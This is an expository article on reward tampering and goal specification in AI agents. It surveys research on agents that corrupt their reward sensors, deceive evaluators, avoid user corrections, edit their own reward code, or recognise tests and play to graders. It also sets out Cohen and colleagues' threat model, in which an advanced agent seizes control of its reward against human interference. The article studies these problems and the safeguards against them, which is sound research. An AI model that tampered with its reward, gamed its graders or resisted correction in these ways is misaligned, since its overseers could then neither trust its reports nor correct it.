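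However, an agent cannot learn how to achieve some goals. Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It receives the same observation whatever it does, so no experiment can help it find out. If the two possibilities are equally likely, it can expect only 1/2 per step, while an agent that knew which action was better would get 1.

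Kosoy uses this case to show a limitation of replacing an unseen reward with its expected value given the history, which is essentially what Hibbard's formula does. The replacement never changes a plan's expected utility, so it doesn't change the agent's choices, but it hides how much the agent loses through ignorance. Suppose the starting state is worth 1/2 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The ignorant agent expects a total of 5, compared with 9.5 for an informed one. But the highest possible total under the replacement reward is 5, so the ignorant agent appears to be doing perfectly.

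Kosoy's remedy is to restrict which goals are allowed. If two states give the same probabilities for all future observations under every course of action, they are the same "instrumental state" and must have the same reward. This rules out the impossible goal in the example, because the states worth 1 and 0 are the same instrumental state. Kosoy compares such a goal to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world would be exactly the same without it.

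The reward must also be continuous, and the reward for a probabilistic mixture of states must be the corresponding average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that the goals meeting these conditions are exactly the ones that some experiment can estimate. An experiment is a way of acting that is certain to stop eventually, together with a bounded score for what the agent observes along the way. It estimates a goal if its average score equals the reward of the state in which it began.

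The experiment doesn't have to be reliable every time. The apricot robot's camera is right 95% of the time, so scoring 1 for an apricot and 0 for an empty plate would give averages of 0.95 and 0.05. Scoring 1.056 and −0.056 instead gives

0.95 × 1.056 − 0.05 × 0.056 = 1 if the plate holds an apricot

0.05 × 1.056 − 0.95 × 0.056 = 0 if it doesn't

Any one look could be wrong, but the errors average out.

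The equivalence works in both directions, so it allows bad goals too. "Look through the camera and score what it shows" is a legitimate experiment, and it gives a high reward to a state with a screen in front of the lens. To rule out the screen, a designer could choose an experiment that includes moving it aside and touching the plate, though a plastic apricot might still pass. Kosoy's restriction ensures that an agent can find out about its goal, but it doesn't ensure that the goal is one the designers intended.

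The agent also doesn't need to run the experiment all the time. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. Opening a shutter lets it see its work, but also makes the machinery thrash and ruin the paperclips. The machine should open the shutter occasionally while it is learning and otherwise keep it closed. If it were rewarded only for paperclips it could see, it would have to keep opening the shutter and ruining paperclips to earn reward.

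Kosoy also gives a learning method for worlds where the agent can see the state but doesn't know what it is worth. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The agent alternates between working and running an experiment to find out. As it looks further ahead, its average loss relative to an agent that knew the world from the start shrinks towards zero. This guarantee assumes that no mistake is irreversible, and it is weaker for longer experiments.

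### Acting when the reward is out of sight

Since 2024, researchers have studied a more practical version of the problem, called a monitored Markov decision process. At each step, a monitor shows the agent either the true reward or nothing. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which pressing a button turns the monitor on but incurs a penalty. The best plan is to go straight to the cell with the reward and leave the monitor off, because the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. But the agent must first press the button to learn where the reward is.

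Some rewards may be impossible to observe. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about such rewards. In their example, going up leads to gold bars, right leads to a snake, and left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never find out which. Suppose the gold is worth 0.5, the treasure 1 and the snake −1. An agent that put the chance of treasure at 90% and maximised expected utility would go left, for an expected 0.8. The cautious agent takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

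If the agent is too cautious early on, it won't discover rewards that are hard but not impossible to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate the cautious strategy with one that seeks out unseen rewards, and they prove that the combination comes close to the best cautious behaviour within a reasonable number of steps. The combination also learned faster than an earlier method in about four dozen small test worlds.

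In larger worlds, an agent has to guess the rewards it can't see from similar cases. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) uses the example of a robot that should keep watering the plants while the owners are away. The paper's agents learn to predict rewards where they can see them, then apply those predictions where they can't. They can generalise too far, as the robot would if it gave a cactus as much water as a fern, so the method makes agents more careful where their predictions are uncertain.

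These results apply to a camera that is switched off, but not to one with a screen in front of it. The framework assumes that the monitor never shows a false reward, so it leaves out tampering.

### Goals that outlast the agent

Alice could care about what happens to the person she saves long after her own death. Kosoy's restriction makes this difficult for a machine. For example, a bodyguard robot might be able to save someone's life only by blocking a bullet with its body, which would destroy it. The simplest way to represent destruction is a special observation that repeats forever. But then all the ways of being destroyed have the same observable consequences, so they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. After its destruction, the robot would therefore get the same reward whether or not its sacrifice saved the person.

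*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers several ways round this. The robot could model itself as a ghost that keeps watching the room but can no longer affect it, though Kosoy considers this too fragile to rely on. Another option is to allow many "dead" states with different rewards, even though the robot could never tell them apart. Wyeth and Hutter's utilities similarly let a designer give a high value to a history that ends with the robot between the gun and the person. The robot can then act on its best estimate of whether the sacrifice will work. However, it isn't guaranteed to learn to do this well, because it will never see how its own sacrifice turns out.

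Kosoy's preferred approach gives the robot an outside adviser. The robot learns for itself about everything it can survive, and relies on the adviser's judgement about actions it can't undo, including those that would destroy it. Kosoy expects such a robot could learn to behave well, but leaves the proof to future work. The robot would also help shut itself down if that was what the adviser would do.

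## Teaching the goal from evidence the agent can corrupt

Hibbard's formula works only if "an apricot is on the plate" matches some variable in the agent's world model. Designers who can't specify that match have to teach it through labelled pictures, rewards, corrections or answers to questions, all of which reach the agent as observations. The agent may therefore infer the wrong variable even from accurate evidence. It may also be able to give itself an easier goal by changing the evidence.

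### Matching a goal to the world

A goal can lose its meaning when the agent's model of the world improves. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things that a model contains. Suppose a robot's first model contains plates and apricots, and its designers define its goal in terms of them. If the robot then switches to a more accurate model that contains only molecules, its utility function refers to things that are no longer in the model.

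De Blanc looked for an automatic way to carry the goal over from the old model to the new one. The agent matches each state of the new model to a mixture of states of the old one, choosing the match that makes the two models change as similarly as possible under the same actions. If a new state is 80% like an old state worth 1 and 20% like an old state worth 0, it is worth 0.8. But the method compares only how states behave, so it can't distinguish things that behave alike. A plastic apricot rolls and stays put much as a real one does, so if the old model left out eating, the match gives no reason to value the real one more.

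John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) adds a second world model, the one in a person's head. Her values depend on latent variables in that model, such as trees, friends and whether a smile is sincere, rather than directly on molecules. She also cares about more than her own estimates of those variables, since she wants people she will never meet to be happy. An AI that serves her has to know what the variables refer to, but some may refer to nothing, as in Wentworth's example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

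If the AI plans with her model, it inherits her mistakes, but if it plans with a better model, the things she cares about may not appear in it. Wentworth thinks this problem can be solved for at least some variables. Examining one tree teaches you about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model would have a use for the concept of a tree.

Asking her questions is of limited help. Suppose the AI shows her pictures of possible worlds and she ranks them. If the pictures of one world don't show a genocide in a distant country, she could rank that world highly. If she gives low ranks to worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, the AI may learn that she objects to the reports rather than to the killings. Ranking the AI's actions instead would require her to predict their consequences. The AI can't learn everything she values from her own choices either, because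 they don't show how much she values the happiness of people whom her choices don't affect.

*Half-baked idea*, a forum post, suggests a shortcut for simple cases. An AI watches a room full of animals through a camera and notes how the images move. It then looks for the world model that contains the most objects moving in that way. A model of the world contains many more of these objects than a model of the camera's screen, because most animals are off camera. The post concedes that this needs some limit on complexity, since otherwise a model could contain any number of such objects. One commenter objects that the AI might find its "animals" among cells or atoms.

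### A test problem

Arbital turns the apricot example into a test for learning methods, though nobody had tried it when the page was written. During training, limits on the robot's motors mean it can earn reward only by putting an apricot on the plate. The limits are then loosened, and some of the new actions earn reward more easily without an apricot. A method passes if the robot uses its new abilities to get apricots onto the plate more effectively. The test doesn't allow switching off the robot's learning after training or giving it a sensor it can never interfere with.

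One approach is causal identification, in which the robot works out what hidden cause lies behind its observations while it is still too limited to interfere with them. Statistics can do this in simple cases. Suppose there is an apricot on the plate half the time, and the robot has a camera that is right 95% of the time, a scale that is right 90% of the time and a smell sensor that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The robot doesn't know these accuracies, but it can measure each pair's covariance, which is how far two readings rise and fall together. It then calculates

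cov(camera, scale) × cov(camera, smell) ÷ cov(scale, smell) = 0.18 × 0.135 ÷ 0.12 = 0.2025

For a cause that is present half the time, this number equals (2q − 1)² ÷ 4, where q is the camera's accuracy, so q is 0.95. The robot has inferred its camera's accuracy without direct access to the plate.

However, the calculation finds whatever the three sensors have in common. If every apricot in training arrived in a trainer's hand, "a trainer has just been here" fits the readings as well as "an apricot is here". The method also relies on the sensors' errors being independent, and the robot can later destroy that independence by tampering with several sensors at once. Somebody still has to build an agent that keeps pursuing the hidden cause once it can fake the evidence.

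The other approach is to train the robot not to tamper. Each time its range of action widens, an extra signal marks which of its new ways of earning reward are fake. After several rounds, the trainers switch the signal off and see whether the robot has learned in general not to tamper. Eliezer Yudkowsky comments on the page that this is closer to something people could try, but he considers it an ad hoc answer to a deep problem. If somebody else interfered with the reward button, a robot that had learned only to avoid tampering itself would have no particular reason to keep fetching apricots. He is more hopeful about a robot that had identified the apricot as the cause.

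### What the labellers marked as a bridge

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) considers an AI that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If the examples train a classifier that looks at camera images, the AI can get the label "bridge" by showing the camera a video of one. The trainers can add examples of video screens labelled "not a bridge", but they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the AI keeps learning after the classifier stops.

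Model-utility learning attempts to do better by having the AI first learn a world model purely for prediction. A classifier then learns from the labelled examples which states of the model count as a bridge. When the AI considers a new trick, the model predicts that no bridge will exist, so the classifier rejects the plan. This also offers a way through an ontological crisis, because the AI can relearn the classifier from the original examples whenever its world model changes.

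The trouble is that the labelling was also an event in the world. "A bridge" is one rule that could explain the labels, and "one of the situations that these people marked as a bridge" is another. The second always fits at least as well, because it is true of the examples by definition. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get 10 wrong. The intended rule, with an error rate of 1%, gives those labels a probability of

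0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 2^(−81)

The unwanted rule predicts every label, including the mistakes, with probability 1. If the AI weighs hypotheses by length, as Hibbard's agent does, it will favour the unwanted rule even if that rule is up to 80 bits longer than the intended one. If the labels were perfect, the two rules would fit equally well and the AI would favour the shorter one. More examples don't help, because each bridge's label records what the labellers marked, so no example can contradict the unwanted rule.

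Demski suggests also asking people about imaginary examples on which the two rules disagree, including bridges in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. *CoinRun* (2023) tried something similar in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. A standard agent learned to go right, and once the coin was moved, the agent picked it up only by accident. The paper's ACE agent found two goals that explained its training, showed a person images in which the goals differed, and received one bit of feedback. It then went straight for the coin, even past monsters that kept the standard agent away.

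This worked because a person can see the difference between a coin and the right-hand wall. No picture can show a person the difference between an apricot and a perfect image of one, so the AI would have to describe what its model contains. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called the problem of getting such descriptions "eliciting latent knowledge". In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and someone could steal the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted to train a "reporter" that reads the internal state and answers questions about it. But a reporter that translates what the AI's model represents would do no better in training than one that predicts what a person watching the camera would say. Their answers differ only when the person is fooled,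 and then the person can't supply the right answer for training. ARC described a series of fixes and a counterexample to each.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and only explains observations and estimates the probabilities of answers. It has much less reason to interfere with a camera than a robot does, because it isn't trying to bring anything about. It still has to connect the question "is there an apricot?" with the right variable, so Demski's problem and ARC's both remain.

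### Learning which goal to have

Suppose the agent can represent the right goal and has to find out which of several goals it is. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) set out the standard design. He started from observation-utility maximisers, which have a utility for each history written in by their designers. They have no reward channel to seize, but the designers have to know the utility function in advance. Dewey's value learner instead has a probability for each possible utility function U, and those probabilities depend on the history h. It scores a plan by

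value = Σ(h) P(h | plan) × Σ(U) P(U | h) × U(h)

*Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's design, illustrates it with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and delivery to the right place is worth 1. Suppose that finding out where she is reduces the total by 0.05. Dewey's formula values each future using the beliefs the drone will have by then, so the drone expects 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 if it finds out first, and it does so. If the formula used the drone's present beliefs instead, either destination would be worth 1/2, and finding out first would lower the total to 0.45.

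Although the agent judges outcomes by its future beliefs, it can't rewrite P(U | h) by altering its own hardware, because that rule is fixed. The second sum in the formula gives a single number for each history, so a value learner is an observation-utility maximiser with a complicated utility function. Its safety depends entirely on the rule for what counts as evidence, which Dewey assumes the designers can supply.

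One simple rule is to update the AI's goal according to what people tell it. The essay tests such rules with a thought experiment about a button that rewrites people's brains. If pressing it would make people say that the AI's goal was something easy, a simple value learner would press it, even if its job was only to flag the nines in a set of handwritten digits. The essay proposes having the AI predict its own goal updates with a model that leaves out its influence on the people supplying them. This model would be false, but it could still remove the incentive to press the button.

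Approximating the formula by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead also gives a machine a reason to tamper with its later planning. Suppose a hedonist who cares only about the next three years takes out a loan that falls due after that. In two years, he will still care about the next three years, and he will spend them worrying about the debt. His best plan today therefore includes preventing that worry.

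### Forbidding suspicious evidence

Everitt and Hutter designed a value learner that uses its reward signal as evidence about the goal, and they show why this needs a safeguard. In their example, a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. Losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should avoid it. But the agent could lose and jam its reward sensor at 1. A working sensor could never read 1 in a lost position if losing were bad, so an agent that trusts the reading would conclude that losing is good and that it has achieved a value of 1. Because the agent can predict this conclusion in advance, it chooses to lose and jam the sensor.

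Everitt and Hutter's safeguard lets the agent take an action only if two forecasts of the reward agree in every state the action might lead to. The first forecast is what the agent expects the sensor to read, and the second is what the reading should be according to its current beliefs about the goal. If the sensor is jammed, the agent is certain that it will read 1, but its beliefs about the goal give that reading a probability of only 1/3, so jamming is forbidden. They prove that, among the permitted actions, the agent picks the one with the highest utility according to its current beliefs. The agent still learns from the rewards it receives.

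The designers have the advantage of not needing to list the ways of tampering or recognise them in the agent's internal state. In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose to jam the sensor. Under most settings, every action permitted to the restricted agent left the sensor unjammed.

The check can still miss a corrupted sensor. If the two hypotheses about losing were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass, because both forecasts would be 50/50. The agent would then learn exactly the wrong goal. Everitt and Hutter list this swap as permitted in their example, but at the example's odds of two to one it fails their test. They expect such accidents to be rare, because tampering takes deliberate effort and the agent has no motive for it.

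This proof also covers only a single action, and it requires the two sets of beliefs to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. To meet that requirement, the designers need a few states where they know the sensor is accurate, plus a list of candidate goals that includes the true one. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works when these conditions hold only roughly.

### Cross-checking and settling for less

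Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can do if some of its rewards are already wrong. In their example, a house robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. Unless the robot knows something about where faults occur, it has as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes as the reward for showering. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any pattern of faults is possible, every agent's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst agent. Even when only a few states are faulty and high rewards are plentiful, an agent that treats reward as evidence and aims for the true reward can settle permanently in a faulty state.

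An ordinary learner is vulnerable to corrupted evidence because it learns a place's reward only by being there. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one has a faulty sensor. The robot reads 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true values could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. Now suppose the robot can get readings for both rooms from either one, and it gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second in both places. Any other pair of values would mean that both sensors were faulty, so 0 and 1 must be right.

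If at most k states are faulty, the agent can learn the true rewards provided it can check each one from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k different states. A robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, and it can hear stories about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Watching what people do is less reliable, because a person's action mainly reveals what they think of the states they can easily reach. Assistance games are based on this kind of learning, and in one constructed case, such an agent misreads a person's actions in one state and stays there forever.

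Cross-checking from different places works for faults confined to one place. It fails if a picture is stuck to the robot's lens, because the picture moves with the robot and corrupts every later check. It also doesn't help if people are mistaken about what is good, because the mistake doesn't depend on where the robot asks them.

When cross-checking isn't possible, the agent can settle for a high observed reward instead of seeking the highest. A quantilising agent picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward is above some threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are faulty and high rewards are common, its average loss is under about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tested this on a small grid with several good squares worth 0.9 and one faulty square with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0.

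| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard method | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax, which chooses more randomly at each step | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The quantilising agent's results varied widely between runs, because it can end up on the faulty square by bad luck. The agent needs good states to far outnumber faulty ones, but one that can build its own delusion boxes could make faulty states very common.

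### Who may change the goal

In practice, people correct a reward function as they find mistakes in it, and the agent can interfere with this process too. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, model this in their grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the function directly by stepping on certain tiles.

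| How the agent judges a plan | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| By its current reward function, allowing for later changes to that function | Leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user, so it keeps collecting rocks |
| By its current reward function, as if that function would never change | Neither touches the tiles nor avoids the user |
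| By its best estimate of what the user intends | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that programs that can rewrite themselves should judge plans by their current reward function. This removes the agent's reason to make both rocks and diamonds earn reward. But an agent that expects a correction also expects its later self to work against its present goal, so it avoids being corrected. An agent that ignores the possibility of correction accepts corrections, but it may leave itself unable to carry out its next goal.

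The researchers need three assumptions to close the remaining routes from tampering to reward in their causal diagrams. First, nothing else in the world may respond to the reward function, or the agent might alter the function to win somebody's trust. Second, the reward must depend only on the state. Third, the agent must not be able to learn anything useful about how the world works from changes to the reward function, or it might provoke the user just to see the reaction. The agent that ignores later changes does not need the third assumption. Luo and colleagues (2026) followed the same logic in a working robot, using re-rendered frames to close the route from the wrong drawer to the reward.

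The agent that estimates the user's intentions is the most useful of the four, but it needs a rule connecting what people say and do with what they want. It can't learn that rule from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. The usual rule assumes that people act more or less rationally, which doesn't cover feedback that the agent has corrupted. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that is guided by what the user would have said if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and waiting. This agent gains nothing by manipulating the user, but it has to predict events that never happen, and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case. Both agents still have a motive to learn faster, which they could do by interrogating the user by force.

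### Approving actions

An evaluator can also judge the agent's actions instead of their results. In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed a version called decoupled approval, in which the agent takes one action and asks about another, choosing the two independently. Suppose people would give the apricot robot 0.9 for doing the work and 0 for tampering, but tampering makes every score read 1. If the robot asks about the action it has just taken, work scores 0.9 and tampering scores 1, so training favours tampering. Now let it tamper half the time and ask about an independent choice:

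average score for work = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95

average score for tampering = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Tampering raises the scores for tampering and for work by the same average amount, so it can't make tampering look better than work. This holds only if the corruption affects all questions fairly evenly. A hack that returned 1 for tampering and 0 for everything else would make tampering look better. The robot also learns less as tampering becomes more common, and if it always tampers, it receives a 1 for every question and learns nothing.

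A 2025 proposal from Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, called MONA, deals with tampering that takes several steps. In ordinary training, a reward at the end of a plan strengthens all the steps that led to it, so a robot rewarded for holding a screen up to the camera also learns to fetch the screen. MONA gives each step credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion of whether it looks like a good idea. Fetching a screen earns nothing unless the overseer sees a point in it. In a simple grid world where an agent could earn extra reward by first blocking a camera's view, ordinary training taught it to block the camera and MONA didn't. Under MONA, a robot that already had the screen in its hand could still earn an immediate reward by raising it. The method also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, which could matter a great deal if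 the AI is much better at planning than its overseer.

### Can any observation separate the goal from the signal?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the problem does not depend on which sensor is used. They grant the designers a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world really is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number that reaches the camera. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so ordinary experience cannot change the odds between them.

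The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis the designers wanted it to believe. No test can refute the other hypothesis, because whatever the agent does, its reward is the number that reaches the camera.

The argument then needs six assumptions:

1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
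2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and will pay for information that is worth the price.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis about the box.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. With enough options, an agent can find some way to secure its reward against interference.
6. If people try to stop it, a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to win.

The first four lead to an agent that runs the test and then tries to control what the camera sees. The last two make this dangerous, because people might get in the way and the agent can always use more resources to make its reward a little safer.

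The second and third assumptions matter because, as with the delusion box, a long future can make even an unlikely hypothesis worth testing. An agent that earns 0.9 per step honestly and could get 1 by controlling the camera would use one step to test a 1% suspicion if it had 10,000 steps ahead, but not if it had five. An agent that gave the camera hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance wouldn't test it even with 10,000 steps ahead. Michael Cohen grants that a chess program is probably like this. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he says that "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a story about a computer on Earth that judges chess games. An agent that works in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

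Turner objects that reward need not become a trained agent's target, which would undermine the argument's starting point. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence about what it should be doing, work out what raises the score, and then do that. The agent therefore behaves as if it wanted reward, whether or not we would call it that. This answer is convincing for agents that have to discover their task as they go, but less so for an agent with a stable job, which may have learned that job as its goal. Cohen would describe that agent as having a very strong bias towards the box, so much of the dispute is about how often training produces such a bias. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay whose estimates he deliberately tilted towards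 optimism, he gave a 3% chance that the third assumption would fail for at least 90% of the very advanced agents that incautious developers might build.

Trainers could try to create the bias by holding up the paper themselves and pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". The agent can then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis is a little more complicated than the earlier one, and Cohen thinks it is worth finding out whether enough such complications would make the agent dismiss it. He thinks using other AI systems to guard the agent is less promising. If the guards are also built to maximise reward, the agent can offer to maximise theirs too, and they have no reason to refuse.

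The test with the paper is also less decisive than it looks. An agent that already treats the reading as evidence about something else, as Everitt and Hutter's does, would conclude that the paper is blocking its camera and keep its goal, just as a driver with a broken fuel gauge still wants fuel in the tank. But it can reason like this only because its designers built in the distinction between the goal and the reading. Cohen and his co-authors are right that an agent won't learn this distinction from observations alone, as the theorem about the robot in the shower also implies. Cohen says he hasn't seen a convincing way to build it in, but he doesn't claim that doing so is impossible.

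The paper also discusses five ways of avoiding the conclusion, and possible problems with each: agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, quantilising agents, agents that infer goals from behaviour, and agents that avoid risk. Cohen and Hutter designed a risk-avoiding agent in 2020. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and scores each plan by its value under the worst of them. With the numbers from the first section, holding up a screen is worth 1 if the camera's picture is what counts and 0.1 if the plate is, so it scores 0.1. Doing the work is worth 0.86 or 0.9, so it scores 0.86, and the agent fetches the apricot without ever finding out which hypothesis is true. It has no reason to test them, because under either hypothesis taken alone the test is a wasted step. The designers have to choose how plausible a hypothesis must be for the agent to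 keep it. If they set the threshold too high, the agent may drop the hypothesis about the plate. If they set it too low, almost every plan ends in disaster under some hypothesis, and the agent does very little without asking for help.

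## Testing which of the two a trained agent pursues

A robot can't tell from ordinary experience whether its reward depends on the plate or on the camera, and its designers can't tell from ordinary training which of the two it has come to pursue. Suppose the apricot robot trains in a kitchen with no screen. If it pursues an apricot on the plate, it manages to put one there 90% of the time. If it pursues a picture of an apricot, it does exactly the same, because fetching the fruit is the only way to get the picture. By Bayes's rule, each success multiplies the odds between the two explanations by

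0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1

so a thousand successes leave the odds where they started.

This can happen with real systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. If some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, the program can guess well from the hospital alone, and its accuracy on those hospitals' images wouldn't reveal that it was doing so.

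### Separating the signal from the state

To find out what an agent pursues, testers train it where the signal and the state agree, then change its surroundings so that they disagree, and record which one it follows. In the kitchen, they could leave a screen on the worktop. Suppose a robot that pursues pictures would hold up the screen 95% of the time, and a robot that pursues apricots would do so by mistake 5% of the time. Seeing the robot hold up the screen once would then multiply the odds that it pursues pictures by 19. Researchers ran a test of this kind in CoinRun when they moved the coin and saw the agent carry on to the right.

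A single trial can easily mislead, so the testers need several controls:

- The agent has to know that the signal and the state have come apart. A robot that doesn't understand screens will fetch the fruit whatever it wants, and a robot that takes the picture for a real apricot may raise the screen while wanting fruit. Before looking at the robot's choice, the testers can check whether its world model correctly predicts both the picture and what will be on the plate.
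- It has to be able to do both things, at roughly the same cost.
- It must not learn during the test. If holding up the screen earns reward, the robot may pick up the habit there and then.
- The testers have to swap the options around, because an agent that always turns left will otherwise seem to have a goal.
- The agent shouldn't recognise the test, or it may do what it thinks the testers want to see.
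- The testers need comparisons, such as the same agent at an earlier stage of training, or a signal that nobody expects it to care about.

Tests also need more than one kind of signal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how goals generalise. A robot might therefore go for a large bright screen and ignore a small dull one, which would be better evidence of a preference for brightness than of whether it pursues signals or states.

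### Demonstrations from 2017 to 2024

One of the best-known cases turned up by accident in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. One robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and people approved. The researchers solved that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

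The robot hand shows that a flawed signal can teach the wrong behaviour, but it's weak evidence about what the robot was pursuing. The signal already didn't match the actual state during training, and hovering in front of the object earned the reward. A simple habit of hovering therefore explains the result as well as any goal about pictures does.

The same is true of much of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published later that year. Their useful innovation was to keep two scores: the reward the agent receives and a hidden measure of how well it does what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent earns reward for every watered tomato it sees, but stepping on a certain square puts a bucket over its head that makes all the tomatoes look watered. In another, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut but is present only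 half the time. Standard learning agents earned high reward but did poorly on the hidden measure, because they used the bucket and took the shortcut when the supervisor was away. But the bucket was available and the supervisor was often absent during training, so the agents had plenty of chances to learn which actions earned the most reward.

In most simulators, nothing in the simulated world can affect how the reward reaches the agent. REALab, which Ramana Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2020, removes that protection. The feedback passes through blocks in a simulated three-dimensional room, and the agent can change the feedback by pushing them. Ordinary reward-maximising agents learned to push the blocks. Agents trained with decoupled approval, in which people judge an action other than the one the agent has just taken, did the task instead.

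All three cases rely on somebody knowing the true state. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built a benchmark for situations where nobody does. It has four sets of text examples, and each example includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements can all be positive either because the outcome occurred or because of tampering. A detector has to tell these cases apart after training on examples known to be free of tampering. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets but were far from perfect. The benchmark doesn't test what an agent pursues, but testers need to be able to detect tampering to run the rest of the procedure outside a simulator.

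In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on a language model. They trained it on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it the chance to edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. A model without this training never edited its reward code in 100,000 attempts. Some of the cheating had carried over to a new situation, though the trained model still nearly always left its reward alone.

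### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models make the test harder because their training data includes a lot of text about tests. During training, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores each answer, and the score is the training signal. Højmark and colleagues, of the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model doesn't count as reward-seeking if it simply does things that score well, as Turner expects most trained agents to do.

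The obvious test is to tell the model in its instructions that the grader rewards one thing and users want another. This sometimes works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account of the study, gives an example from a late version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. A user asked the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

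But models can also recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between graders and users as a test and submitted the style that users wanted. Another model said it should choose the users because graders would reward that, so it appeared loyal to users while trying to please a grader.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle which of the two it pursues either. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. There, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

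Højmark and colleagues therefore put the conflict into the model's general knowledge. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. Further training on these documents gave the model the belief without showing it any sign of a test. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, never what AI models did, because the model might have copied that behaviour.

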